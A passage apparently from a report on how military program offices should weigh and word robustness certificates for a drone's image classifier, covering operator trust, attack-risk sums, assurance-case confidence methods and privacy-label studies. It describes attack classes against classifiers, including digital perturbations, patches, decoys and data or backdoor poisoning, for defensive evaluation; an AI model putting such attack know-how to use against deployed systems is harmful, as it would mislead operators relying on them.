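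Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations. A reader of *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reasonably objected that people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. The same reader pointed to press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, however, think the early reporting on this was probably wrong.

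Operators' distrust of a correct system can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under stress. Horowitz and Kahn give an example of too much trust. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because of a faulty automated identification and crews' habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

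The West Point study is weaker evidence of too little trust than it appears. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds. The AI system gave correct advice in only about half of the rounds, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. But the study counts advice as followed only if the person changed their answer, and the cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice. Most of these "rejections" were therefore probably cases in which the cadet already agreed with the AI system.

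That leaves the Israeli result as the main evidence of under-reliance, and it doesn't support certificates in particular. The participants became more willing to act when they had more information about the target. A certificate of radius 1.0 doesn't show whether the vehicle in the picture is a tank. If operators distrust the drone because they don't know how it performs in dust or against decoys, the proper remedy is to test it under those conditions and tell them the results. A certificate might raise their trust anyway, but for the wrong reason.

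### Less time and fewer testers

A program office with enough time and expertise can read a certificate properly. In 2023 the National Academies found that the US Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and acquiring AI. One speaker told their committee about this type of testing: "We are not classically trained to do this."

Conditions have since become harder. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which independently oversees the testing of major weapons, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department's January 2026 AI strategy then created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The strategy also requires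 the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of release.

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigned no office or money to assurance, while repeating the demand to deploy new models within a month. They expect this haste to backfire, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it.

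The 30-day rule doesn't apply to a small image classifier like the drone's, but the board's waivers could. A program office in a hurry would find a certificate convenient because the contractor has already produced it, it requires no test range or aircraft, and it comes with a proof. A red-team exercise against paint and decoys takes weeks and may reveal failures. The same pressure made the Nimrod's paperwork attractive, and a smaller testing office has fewer people to object. GAO found a mild version of this staffing problem in the Common Criteria scheme, which lost about ten qualified reviewers in one year while 142 products were in evaluation. Each replacement needed one to two years of training.

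So far this is a prediction based on incentives. No program office is publicly known to have used a robustness certificate to justify skipping a test.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report on their security practices and on concerning behaviour by their models. At least every 90 days, the companies would have to certify that the information was still accurate. "Certify" here means that a company vouches for its own report, so a program office could soon have a file that uses the same word for a mathematical proof and for a company's signed statement.

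### The experiment nobody has run

Two fairly cheap experiments would test the charge of false confidence directly.

The first experiment would study buyers. Researchers would give testers and program staff a file on the reconnaissance drone and ten weeks of red-team time to allocate. The files would be identical, except that half, chosen at random, would include the certificate. Participants would divide the weeks among tests of small digital changes, paint and decoys, attacks on the data link, and poisoned training data. They could give up any weeks they didn't want in exchange for earlier delivery.

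If supporters are right that a certificate frees a red team for other work, participants who see it will move weeks from small digital changes to paint and decoys. If Cullen and colleagues are right, those participants will return unused weeks, or spend fewer on paint and decoys than the other group. If individual choices about paint and decoys vary with a standard deviation of three weeks, detecting an average cut of one week would take about 140 people in each group. Some participants should also work to a tight deadline, since that is when people are most tempted to rely on a convenient document.

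The second experiment would adapt the aircraft task for operators. Each operator would label a frame from the drone, see the classifier's label and decide whether to change their own. One group would hear nothing about testing, another would hear that the classifier had passed extensive tests, and a third would hear that it was certified robust. The classifier would make the same mistakes for everyone, some on frames with small digital changes and some on frames with decoys or painted vehicles.

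False confidence would lead operators to accept wrong labels more often on the decoys and painted vehicles, which the certificate doesn't cover. Researchers should count only frames on which the operator and the classifier first disagreed, to avoid the problem with the West Point figure. If operators normally accept 8% of such wrong labels, detecting a rise to 12% would take about 880 decisions per group. With eight suitable frames per operator, each group would need at least 110 operators, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

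Kahn and colleagues recruited 236 cadets from a single course by offering a little extra credit, so operators shouldn't be hard to find. Program staff are scarcer and busier, but the first experiment, the one on them, matters more because they decide whether anyone tests the drone against decoys.

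## How much a certificate should raise confidence in the whole system

A program office that reads the drone's certificate correctly and keeps its full set of tests still has to decide how much the certificate should count toward accepting the drone. Simple arithmetic gives a rough answer, and safety engineers have proposed several more formal ones.

### Adding up the attack risk

Attack risk here means the chance that a randomly chosen attack on the drone's classifier succeeds. It is the sum, over all attack classes, of each class's share of attacks multiplied by its success rate. The figures in this example are invented because nobody has published real ones.

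| Attack class | Share of attacks | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digital changes | 5% | 0.8 | 0.040 |
| Patches | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Camouflage | 50% | 0.4 | 0.200 |
| Other | 20% | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.425 |

A small digital change is one with a length below 1.0. If the classifier has 60% certified accuracy at that radius, and pictures in the field resemble the test images, such changes can succeed at most 40% of the time. Lowering their success rate from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the overall risk by less than 5%, to 0.405.

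Attackers may respond by changing methods. If all the attackers who made small digital changes switch to patches, which work half the time, the total is 0.41. Three quarters of the benefit remains, because patches work less often than the small digital changes did.

It is easier for attackers to make the same kind of change larger. An intruder who can write to the video feed has no reason to stop at a length of 1.0 when people miss changes of length 12. If the larger changes succeed 80% of the time, the total returns to 0.425 and the certificate provides no benefit. To claim the benefit, the program office needs a reason why attackers can't make larger changes, such as an archive that compares two copies of each picture.

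The certified model may also be weaker in other respects. Suppose its lower accuracy raises the other three success rates by 0.05 each. If no attackers switch, the total is 0.4525, which is worse than having no certificate. If attackers also switch to patches, the total is 0.46.

These results depend heavily on the 5%. The next table varies that share and keeps the other three classes in the same proportions to one another.

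| Share of small digital changes | No certificate | Certificate, no side effects | Certificate, weaker elsewhere | Weaker elsewhere, attackers switch to patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.425 | 0.405 | 0.453 | 0.460 |
| 25% | 0.504 | 0.404 | 0.441 | 0.479 |
| 50% | 0.603 | 0.403 | 0.428 | 0.503 |
| 80% | 0.721 | 0.401 | 0.411 | 0.531 |

Small digital changes might realistically make up 50% of attacks on an image archive that accepts files from strangers, and the certificate would then be among the most useful defences available. The certificate gains 0.4 on each small digital attack and loses 0.05 on every other attack, so it is a net benefit if more than one attack in nine is a small digital change. If attackers switch to patches, the gain is only 0.25 and the threshold rises to one in six.

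The sum leaves out how much harm each attack does. Kapusta and colleagues define risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability, and a subtle change to the feed could be unusually harmful if it misled analysts for months. If a successful small digital change does more than about 2.4 times the harm of any other successful attack, the certificate is worth having even at a 5% share with the weaker model. But the sum also leaves out the extra mistakes that the smoothed classifier makes on pictures nobody has attacked, which count against the certificate.

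### A proof and a test together

The sum treats the success rates as known. In practice the program office has two kinds of evidence about them, attack tests and certificates, and needs to know how much confidence they justify together. A UK defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested supporting claims about software with one argument from logical proof and another from statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much confidence the second argument, or "leg", adds to the first.

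Their example is a protection system that should fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In the testing leg, the system handles thousands of realistic demands without a failure. In the proof leg, someone verifies that it meets its specification. Either leg can be misleading, because the specification may be wrong, and so may the "oracle", the testers' procedure for deciding whether each result was correct. The two doubts are probably related, because one person's misunderstanding of the job could have caused both errors.

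Littlewood and Wright measure doubt as the probability an expert would give to the claim being false. In one of their examples, the doubt is 0.12 after the proof alone, 0.12 after the tests alone and 0.045 after both. Combining them helps, but multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014 and understate the doubt by a factor of three. In another example, the expert thinks the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right, and that if one is wrong, there is an even chance the other is wrong too. Adding a proof to 4,602 successful tests then lowers the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062.

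Favorable evidence can even reduce confidence. In one example, the expert starts out 80% confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 successful tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. Both together give only 96.7%, so an expert who already had the test results would become less confident after learning of the proof.

This happens because the expert already thought a flawless system very unlikely, so the proof would succeed less than 1% of the time if the specification were correct. In the model, the proof is certain to succeed if the specification is wrong. A successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to 3.9%. It also casts doubt on the tests, because the expert believes that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle.

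Littlewood and Wright say that some of the numbers in this example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold such beliefs. They found no example of the reverse, in which successful tests reduced the confidence gained from a proof, but in one example 19,921 successful tests raised that confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

For the drone, the red team attacked the same 1,000 images that the contractor used for certification, with the same labels. If those images look nothing like the battlefield, the certified figure of 600 and the tested figure of 680 are both wrong about performance in the field. Together, the two figures are therefore only slightly better evidence about that performance than either one alone. The program office would learn more if the red team attacked images that the contractor had never seen.

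Suppose a contractor reports 95% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, when the best published methods reach 60% to 67% on ImageNet. The classifier may be excellent, or the task may be easy, but the test set may also consist mostly of empty fields, or the certification code may have a bug. Reviewers should investigate a result that good before giving it any weight.

### The probability that a component is perfect

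A proof can do much more for a component simple enough that it might never fail. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) considered systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident alone. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where a computer system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor.

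Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels, because a situation that defeats one is often difficult for the other too. Littlewood and Rushby avoided this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. They asked how likely it is to be "perfect", meaning that it will never have a critical failure however long it runs. A channel is either perfect or not, whatever the situation, so its perfection has nothing to do with which situations are difficult. They also assumed the worst about an imperfect channel, that it fails every time the complex one does. The result is

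probability of system failure ≤ pA × pB

where pA is the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and pB is the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

Nobody knows these two values exactly, and a mistake in the requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for shared causes of failure, which gives C + pA × pB. For a system with very little shared machinery, they suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value of C. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the total is 0.00002.

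The drone's classifier can't be the simple channel. A single failure in testing refutes a claim of perfection, and this classifier mislabels 230 of 1,000 clean images. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a 23% error rate is far too high for that as well. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from having a valid proof, because software can be proved to meet a specification that is itself flawed.

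The program that checks signatures on video frames could qualify, though. Suppose the drone sends its video to a ground station, which checks each frame's signature before classifying the frame. An enemy who alters a frame in transit has to get past the check and then fool the classifier. If the chance that the check is imperfect is 2%, an invented figure, and altered frames fool the classifier 80% of the time, the bound is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. A certificate that lowers the 80% to 40% would halve the bound to 0.008.

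If there is also a 5% chance that the enemy has taken over the ground-station computer, which runs both programs, the totals become 0.066 without the certificate and 0.058 with it. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the shared computer, so the office would gain more by protecting that computer than by certifying the classifier. The formula was built for demands that arrive at random, but an enemy picks the frame and the attack, so pA should be the success rate of the best attack the enemy could mount.

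### Counting the doubts that remain

Eliminative argumentation is a way to judge evidence without estimating probabilities. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013), a paper funded by the US Defense Department, argues that confidence in a claim grows only as people remove reasons for doubting it. On this view, a successful test adds no confidence until someone explains which doubt it removes.

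They sort defeaters into three kinds, and the drone has examples of each:

- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as an inflatable tank that the drone reports as real.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is invalid, such as a bug in the certification code.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion might not follow from valid evidence, such as test images that don't resemble the battlefield.

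If reviewers have listed six defeaters and removed four, they record their confidence as "4 out of 6". Goodenough and colleagues insist that this isn't a fraction or a probability.

*Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) applies the method to proofs. A proof rules out counterexamples only if three other doubts are removed: the proof might contain an error, its model might not match the real system, or the theorem might not express the property that people care about. The paper illustrates this with Pythagoras's theorem, by which a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 has a long side of exactly 5. Suppose someone measures a real triangle and is 99% confident that each short side is within 0.02 of its stated length, and that the angle between them is within one degree of a right angle. Because of the uncertainty in these measurements,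 that person can be only 66% confident that the long side is within 0.02 of 5, even though the theorem is certain.

If the method is applied strictly, the drone's contractor earns no credit for claim 4, that small digital changes do not alter the output. In the hypothetical test, the red team made the classifier mislabel 90 images that it had labelled correctly, and each is a counterexample. The certificate supports only a weaker claim, that the classifier keeps at least 60% of its labels correct under any small change. It removes the doubt that a cleverer attacker could push the figure below 60%.

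Suppose reviewers list six defeaters for claim 3, that labels stay correct when an enemy interferes with the images. One is that small changes could push accuracy below 60%. The others are larger digital changes, patches, camouflage, decoys and poisoned training data. A certificate that nobody questions moves the score from 0 out of 6 to 1 out of 6. If the reviewers instead list three specific doubts about the certificate, those three replace the original defeater. Once the contractor has answered them all, the score is 3 out of 8, which is higher than 1 out of 6 even though the same five defeaters are still open.

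So a contractor could improve the score by dividing easy doubts into smaller ones. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method doesn't define how much removing a defeater should raise confidence. Goodenough and colleagues would probably accept this, because they say the total is not very interesting and that reviewers should look at the remaining doubts.

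At least one company uses the method on commercial products. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* reports that engineers now record all their doubts about a system's safety and argue that it is unsafe, then try to eliminate those arguments. This is close to what Leveson asked for, and it uses confirmation bias to help engineers find flaws. The list of five open defeaters is the useful output for the program office.

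### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 combines several of these ideas. Reviewers check that the argument is logically sound, estimate probabilities if they wish, challenge the case with defeaters, and judge the risks that remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to part of an argument that an advanced AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks.

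Barrett and colleagues combined probabilities in two ways. One multiplies the confidence in each component of the argument. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which is safer because it works even when the doubts are related. The part they studied had only seven components, but 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each. They expect high confidence to be even harder to reach for a complete argument, although they note that several independent arguments for the same claim might help.

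The same calculation shows where the drone's contractor should spend money. The scoped version of claim 4 says that for about 60% of the frames the drone receives, no small digital change alters a correct label. Suppose reviewers have these invented levels of confidence in what it rests on:

| Component | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The certificates are correct | 99.9% |
| The drone runs the certified model | 98% |
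| The computer's arithmetic matches the proof | 99% |
| Field images resemble the test images | 80% |

Multiplying the figures gives 77.5%, and subtracting the total of the doubts from 100% gives 76.9%. If the contractor made the certificates completely certain by using a method with no sampling error, the product would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. Better test images that raised the last figure to 95% would add more than 14 points.

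Barrett and colleagues also distinguish a probability stated in the claim from the confidence people have in the argument. If the contractor lowered its claim from 60% of frames to 50%, the claim would allow for harder pictures in the field and deserve more confidence. A program office needs both numbers to judge how strong the claim is and how well the argument supports it.

### Why the numbers may not be trustworthy

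All the confidence figures above depend on somebody's judgement, and the rules for combining them may be faulty. In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published techniques. For nine of the techniques, they found cases that gave implausible results. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example from which to build a fair counterexample.

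In six techniques, good evidence could hide missing or contrary evidence. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence on all of them, one technique gave the safety claim a score of 0.801 out of 1. They then replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that counted heavily against safety. The score fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the technique. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into a single entry, without changing the system or its evidence, the score fell to 0.079.

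A contractor could exploit simple averaging by entering certificate results as many separate items. Suppose the drone scores 0.9 on one certificate result and 0.05 on a decoy test, which it fails. If the program office averages the two scores, the result is 0.475, which looks bad. But if the contractor reported certified accuracy at twenty radii, from 0.05 to 1.0, and each scored 0.9, the average would rise to 0.86 even though the drone still couldn't tell a decoy from a tank.

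Another technique gave little weight to an important doubt, whether the hazard list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. They found little evidence that any of the techniques works. The best evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques when deciding whether to field a critical system, unless strong evidence shows the results are trustworthy.

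Their criticism doesn't apply directly to Littlewood and Wright, who used a model to understand how arguments combine and did not offer it as a scoring method. But Littlewood and Wright share the worry. They found their very simple model surprisingly hard to understand, and warned that people who just feed numbers into such models could gain unwarranted confidence.

Assurance 2.0 answers part of the criticism by having reviewers establish that the argument is sound before they calculate anything, so a failed decoy test would break the argument and could not be averaged away. This deals with hidden counter-evidence but not with the quality of the estimates. Barrett and colleagues tried to make estimates reproducible by having language models act as a panel of experts. Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that reproducible estimates can still be wrong, since a method that always reports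 "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable. Barrett and colleagues concede that credible numbers are very hard to obtain, and defend the exercise mainly by arguing that it leads to better safety cases.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes rules for calculating confidence across a whole argument, with separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Separating uncertainty from disbelief is sensible for the drone, since having no decoy test is different from failing one. But the paper illustrates its rules with a simple example, and Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was that a plausible example doesn't show that a method can be trusted. They wanted to know whether different analysts reach similar scores for the same case, and whether systems with low scores later have more accidents.

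The attack-risk sum has the same weakness as the averages. A certificate that lowers the total by 0.02 would exactly offset a rise in camouflage's success rate from 0.40 to 0.44, so the total wouldn't show the rise. The sum is useful for finding which unknown matters most, such as whether small digital changes make up more than a ninth of attacks, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether the drone passes.

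### Rules for a program office

A program office can use certificates sensibly without trusting any of these numbers very far. Six rules follow from the arguments above.

1. **A certificate must not offset a failed physical test.** The office should set a separate limit for each attack class. If it allows camouflage to succeed 45% of the time and the red team manages 60%, the drone fails, however good its certificates are.
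2. **All certificates from one method count as one item of evidence.** Results at more radii describe the same classifier under the same assumptions, so they shouldn't add weight.
3. **The certified model has to compete with an uncertified one.** The same red team should attack both, with permission to switch methods whenever one stops working. This measures the side effects and the switching that the invented example had to assume.
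4. **The office should calculate the break-even share from those results and take it to its threat analysts.** They may be unable to say whether small digital changes make up 5% or 10% of attacks, but they only have to judge whether the share is above the break-even point. If they can't, the certificate should do no more than decide between bids that are otherwise equal.
5. **A certificate can replace only the tests that it makes redundant.** Those are attacks within the certified radius on the certified images, using the model that will fly. The office should still run a sample of them, because one success would reveal a false certificate or a fault in the code.
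6. **An unusually good result needs an explanation before it earns credit.** The quickest check is to have independent testers repeat the certification on images the contractor hasn't seen, and to report the results for vehicles and empty ground separately.

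## How a certificate should be worded

The six rules help only if the people applying them can tell from the paperwork what a certificate covers. Nobody appears to have tested different wordings for robustness certificates, but researchers have done so for differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that also depends on one obscure number.

Differential privacy adds random noise to an organisation's statistics so that any given result is almost as likely whether or not a particular person's data was included. With a privacy parameter ε (epsilon), one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.6 for ε = 0.5 and about 55 for ε = 4, so smaller values give more privacy. Cullen and colleagues mention that differential privacy can be used to derive smoothing certificates, so the two guarantees are also related mathematically.

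### What people believed after reading a description

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic papers, and condensed them into six typical ones. They then asked 1,208 American online workers to imagine sharing their salary or medical records. Six groups read one description each and a seventh read none. All participants then judged whether their data could leak in each of six ways, such as through a hacker, a court order or a published graph.

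The right answers depend on who adds the noise. In the "local" version, each person's device adds it before sending anything, which typically protects against all six leaks. In the "central" version, the organisation keeps the raw data and adds noise only to what it publishes. Published graphs are safe, but a hacker who breaks in can read all the raw data. None of the six descriptions specified the version, and neither did most of the 76.

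People guessed at what the descriptions left out. Reading either that differential privacy is the "gold standard" or that Apple and Uber use it nearly doubled the odds that someone expected protection from hackers, which the central version does not provide. A promise of "almost no risk" multiplied those odds by 2.6. The Apple and Uber description did not significantly raise the expectation that graphs would be safe, although both the central and local versions provide that protection. Cummings and colleagues did not correct for making 36 such comparisons, so some of the weaker effects may be due to chance.

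The wording of the descriptions changed people's beliefs, but none of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data. A program officer who overrates a certificate might therefore still order the same tests.

### Which explanations of the number people understood

Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tried to explain ε itself. Their 963 participants, also American online workers, imagined giving a bad review to a manager who might retaliate. The company would add noise to the number of bad reviews before the manager saw it. The researchers compared three explanations, each at one of four values of ε.

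- One gave odds in words. At ε = 0.5, 39 out of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to suspect an employee who stayed out of the survey, and 61 out of 100 would do so if the employee took part.
- Another added a picture of 100 icons to the same odds.
- The last gave no odds and listed five reports the manager might receive in each case.

Participants then answered two true-or-false questions about the risk. Compared with people who saw sample reports, those who read the odds had 4.7 times the odds of a higher score, and those who also saw icons had 7.6 times the odds. People who saw sample reports did worse than people who read a plain description of a survey with no privacy protection.

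Of the explanations tested, people understood the sample reports least, yet those who saw them were the most willing to take part or answer truthfully. This is a reason for caution about illustrating a certificate with a few example pictures. *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2023), by the same five researchers, advises stating the implications explicitly and in concrete terms.

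### What carries over to a program office

Program staff have more time than online workers, can question the contractor and are probably better with numbers, which helped participants in the ε experiment. The sizes of these effects may therefore be different for program staff. They probably still fill gaps with guesses, because specialists do too. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a data release whose unclear wording led differential privacy researchers to think the guarantee was weaker than it was, until the people behind the release explained it.

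Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 experts about what a standard privacy label should contain. Eight stressed the "unit of privacy", which specifies whether the guarantee protects a person, a device or a single record, and seven said that people often overlook it. "Everything besides epsilon is overlooked," one said. People can easily make the same mistake with a certified radius, since a radius of 1.0 means little without the norm, the image size and the test set.

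Certificates are harder to explain than ε. Nanayakkara and colleagues could turn ε into odds because they had specified everything the manager knew. But nobody knows how large a change an enemy will make to the drone's pictures, so an honest label can't give the odds that an attack will fail, only the share of test pictures that would survive a change of a stated size.

### How seL4 discloses its assumptions

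seL4, the operating system core that isolated the camera software on DARPA's test aircraft, has a public list of what its proofs take for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is for technical readers who know nothing about formal verification. It has several features worth copying.

It gives the size of the unproved parts, including about 340 lines of low-level code for one family of processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code. Where an assumption affects only one proof, it names that proof. It also tells users what they must do, such as verify the software that drives devices able to write to memory without going through the processor. On one point, it admits that readers have to trust the developers to have found all the necessary conditions. It advises anyone worried about the proof to "be worried about the assumptions" instead.

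The seL4 project's record supports that advice. The project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the developers finished the main proof in 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. The proofs apply only to listed configurations, and a robustness certificate needs the same restriction.

### Naming the attacks

A list of excluded attacks is easier to check if everyone uses the same names. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives each class of attack a code, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, which plants a hidden trigger in the model.

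NIST's attack codes are too broad to define what a certificate covers. The code for evasion, NISTAML.022, includes physical attacks as well as invisible pixel changes. A contractor could truthfully write "provides certified protection against NISTAML.022" and still mislead anyone who looked up the code. The certificate has to give both the code and the maximum change to the input that the guarantee covers.

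A certificate should mention crude attacks by name. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector was unsure about. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. The certificate should also describe in plain words the threats that the taxonomy leaves out or doesn't fit well. The taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity, and an inflatable tank fits it awkwardly because a decoy is a new object, not an altered input.

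### What "certified robust" lets a reader assume

Suppose the contractor's brochure describes the drone's classifier as "certified robust". A reader could draw at least six false conclusions.

- **An independent body approved it.** In aviation, "certified" usually means that a regulator has signed something. Here the contractor ran a calculation.
- **It resists attacks in general.** The proof covers digital changes of Euclidean length below 1.0.
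- **It covers every picture.** It covers 600 of the 1,000 test pictures, and none of the frames the drone receives in flight.
- **The labels are right.** A certificate shows only that a label is stable.
- **The drone is robust.** The contractor certified a classifier, and the cropping software, data link and crew are outside the proof.
- **It will stay robust.** Retraining ends the guarantee.

Adding "at radius 1.0" would correct only the second, and only for a reader who knows the norm. Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to present certificates as constrained assurances, tied to a threat model, a limit on the change and a distribution of data. The wordings below try to do that for three kinds of reader.

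### An entry for the assurance case

The entry uses the report's running example, including the assumption that 100 of the test pictures show vehicles and 10 of those have certificates. The other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For 600 of 1,000 test pictures, the classifier gives the right label and no covered change can replace it with a wrong one. A change near the limit may make the drone abstain. |
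| Model | Parameter file 4.2, checksum attached, with noise σ = 0.5. The flight software votes over 100 noisy copies and abstains on close votes. |
| Covered changes | Any change to the 150,528 numbers entering the classifier (scale 0 to 1) with a Euclidean length below 1.0. The attacker may know everything about the model but cannot alter it. |
| Share covered | All pictures: 60 in 100. Vehicles: 10 in 100. Empty ground: 66 in 100. |
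| Test pictures | The program office chose them. All come from one region, in summer and clear weather. |
| Chance of error | At most 0.1% per picture, so on average no more than one false certificate per 1,000 pictures tested. |
| Accuracy without attack | 77 in 100, compared with 89 in 100 for the same network without smoothing. |
| Attack test | The red team, keeping to the covered changes, left 68 in 100 right. |
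| Known side effect | On certified pictures of empty ground, the classifier cannot report a vehicle so faint that it changes the picture by less than 1.0. |
| Excluded attacks | All other evasion (NISTAML.022 and .025), including patches, paint, blurring and larger digital changes; poisoning of the data or model (.013, .023, .051); decoys; jamming; intrusion into the drone's computers. |
| Void after | Retraining, compression, or a change to the noise, voting rule, processor, or cropping and resizing software. |
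| Share no longer applies | In snow or dust, in a new region or with a new camera. |

The last two rows are separate because retraining voids the certificates, while snow only makes the figure of 60 in 100 a poor estimate of what the drone will encounter.

The accuracy row is included because experts in the label study wanted to know how much usefulness is lost in exchange for a guarantee. One of them also feared that organisations would use such figures to talk people out of privacy. The equivalent risk here, that a contractor would talk buyers out of robustness, is small because a contractor selling a certificate has no reason to exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

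### Two sentences for the program office

> In 60% of test pictures, but only 10% of those that show a vehicle, no digital change of length below 1.0 (slightly more than turning one pixel from black to mid-grey) can make the drone report a wrong label. The proof does not cover paint, decoys, patches, bad weather or larger digital changes, each of which still needs its own test.

Both figures are out of 100 because people often misjudge ratios with different denominators, such as 1 in 10 and 10 in 100. Nanayakkara and colleagues used a constant 100 for this reason. The exclusions come straight after the guarantee so that nobody can quote a page that has one without the other. The US Common Criteria scheme took a similar approach when it replaced general grades with named profiles.

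### What to tell the operator

The operator should not be told about the certificate. The drone certifies no frames in flight, so the certificate could not improve any decision the operator makes. Mentioning a proof could also make operators defer more without good reason, as the claim of extensive testing did with the West Point cadets.

The space on the screen is better used for the results of physical tests. If the red team has fooled the classifier with decoys and paint, the line could be:

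> Decoys and paint can fool this classifier. Confirm the target another way before acting.

The image archive that compares two copies of every picture is an exception. An analyst there could receive a certificate for the picture they are viewing. It could be worded "Tampering on one route did not change this label, but the label may still be wrong."

### Making the radius visible

Turning one pixel from black to mid-grey is a change of length 0.87, which is almost the whole certified radius. Most people can picture that, but they may need to be told that the attacker can spread the same length over many pixels.

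A paper ruler would help officials compare the certified radius with other changes to an image. If one centimetre stands for the certified radius, changes that people can hardly see extend to about 12 centimetres. The striped paint on a truck 20 pixels across is at 17 centimetres, and turning a 30 by 30 pixel patch from black to white is at 52. An official can see from this ruler how little the certificate covers, without having to learn what a norm is.

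Example pictures are riskier because a picture altered by 1.0 looks the same as the original. A viewer might conclude that the classifier withstands any invisible change, when it may fail at 2. The sample reports in the ε experiment are a reason for caution, although people had to infer probabilities from random numbers, which is harder than comparing pictures. If the contractor includes pictures, one of them should show the faint vehicle that the classifier is guaranteed to miss, with the counts out of 100 beside it.

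### Which recommendations have evidence behind them

Nobody has tested these wordings. The support for each part varies.

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Avoid unqualified praise such as "certified robust" | Experiment on lay people, about privacy (Cummings and colleagues) |
| Give counts out of 100 | Experiment on lay people, about privacy (Nanayakkara and colleagues) |
| Don't rely on examples alone | The same experiment, by a looser analogy |
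| Write separate versions for different readers | Opinions of 12 privacy experts (Dibia and colleagues) |
| List assumptions and the events that void the certificate | seL4's practice, and judgement |
| Put exclusions next to the guarantee | Judgement |
| Use the NIST codes with a limit | Judgement |
| Tell the operator nothing | Judgement, with indirect support from the cadet experiment |

Researchers could test the most important of these cheaply in the experiment with buyers proposed earlier, by giving one group the brochure's label and another the two sentences.

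### Will anyone read the caveats?

Readers may skip a full entry with twelve rows, and several of the privacy experts worried about overloading people. All 12 experts supported a layered label, with a summary on top and details beneath, but the researchers had suggested the layers to them. Two experts wanted a middle layer for readers who are neither specialists nor the public, a group that includes most of a program office.

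Many people will read only the top layer of a certificate, so they can miss caveats in the layers below. For example, the seL4 home page advertises proofs of properties including the "absence of information leakage", and its one-line summary of the assumptions omits side channels. The caveat that the proof does not cover leaks through timing appears only on the full page. A reader who stopped at the home page would believe that the proof rules out these leaks, which the developers deny. The two sentences for the program office therefore have to be accurate on their own.

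### Will contractors stop certifying?

Cautious wording might also discourage contractors from producing certificates, since a contractor who can't print "certified robust" may prefer to spend the money elsewhere. The program office would then lose a robustness figure that careless testing can't inflate.

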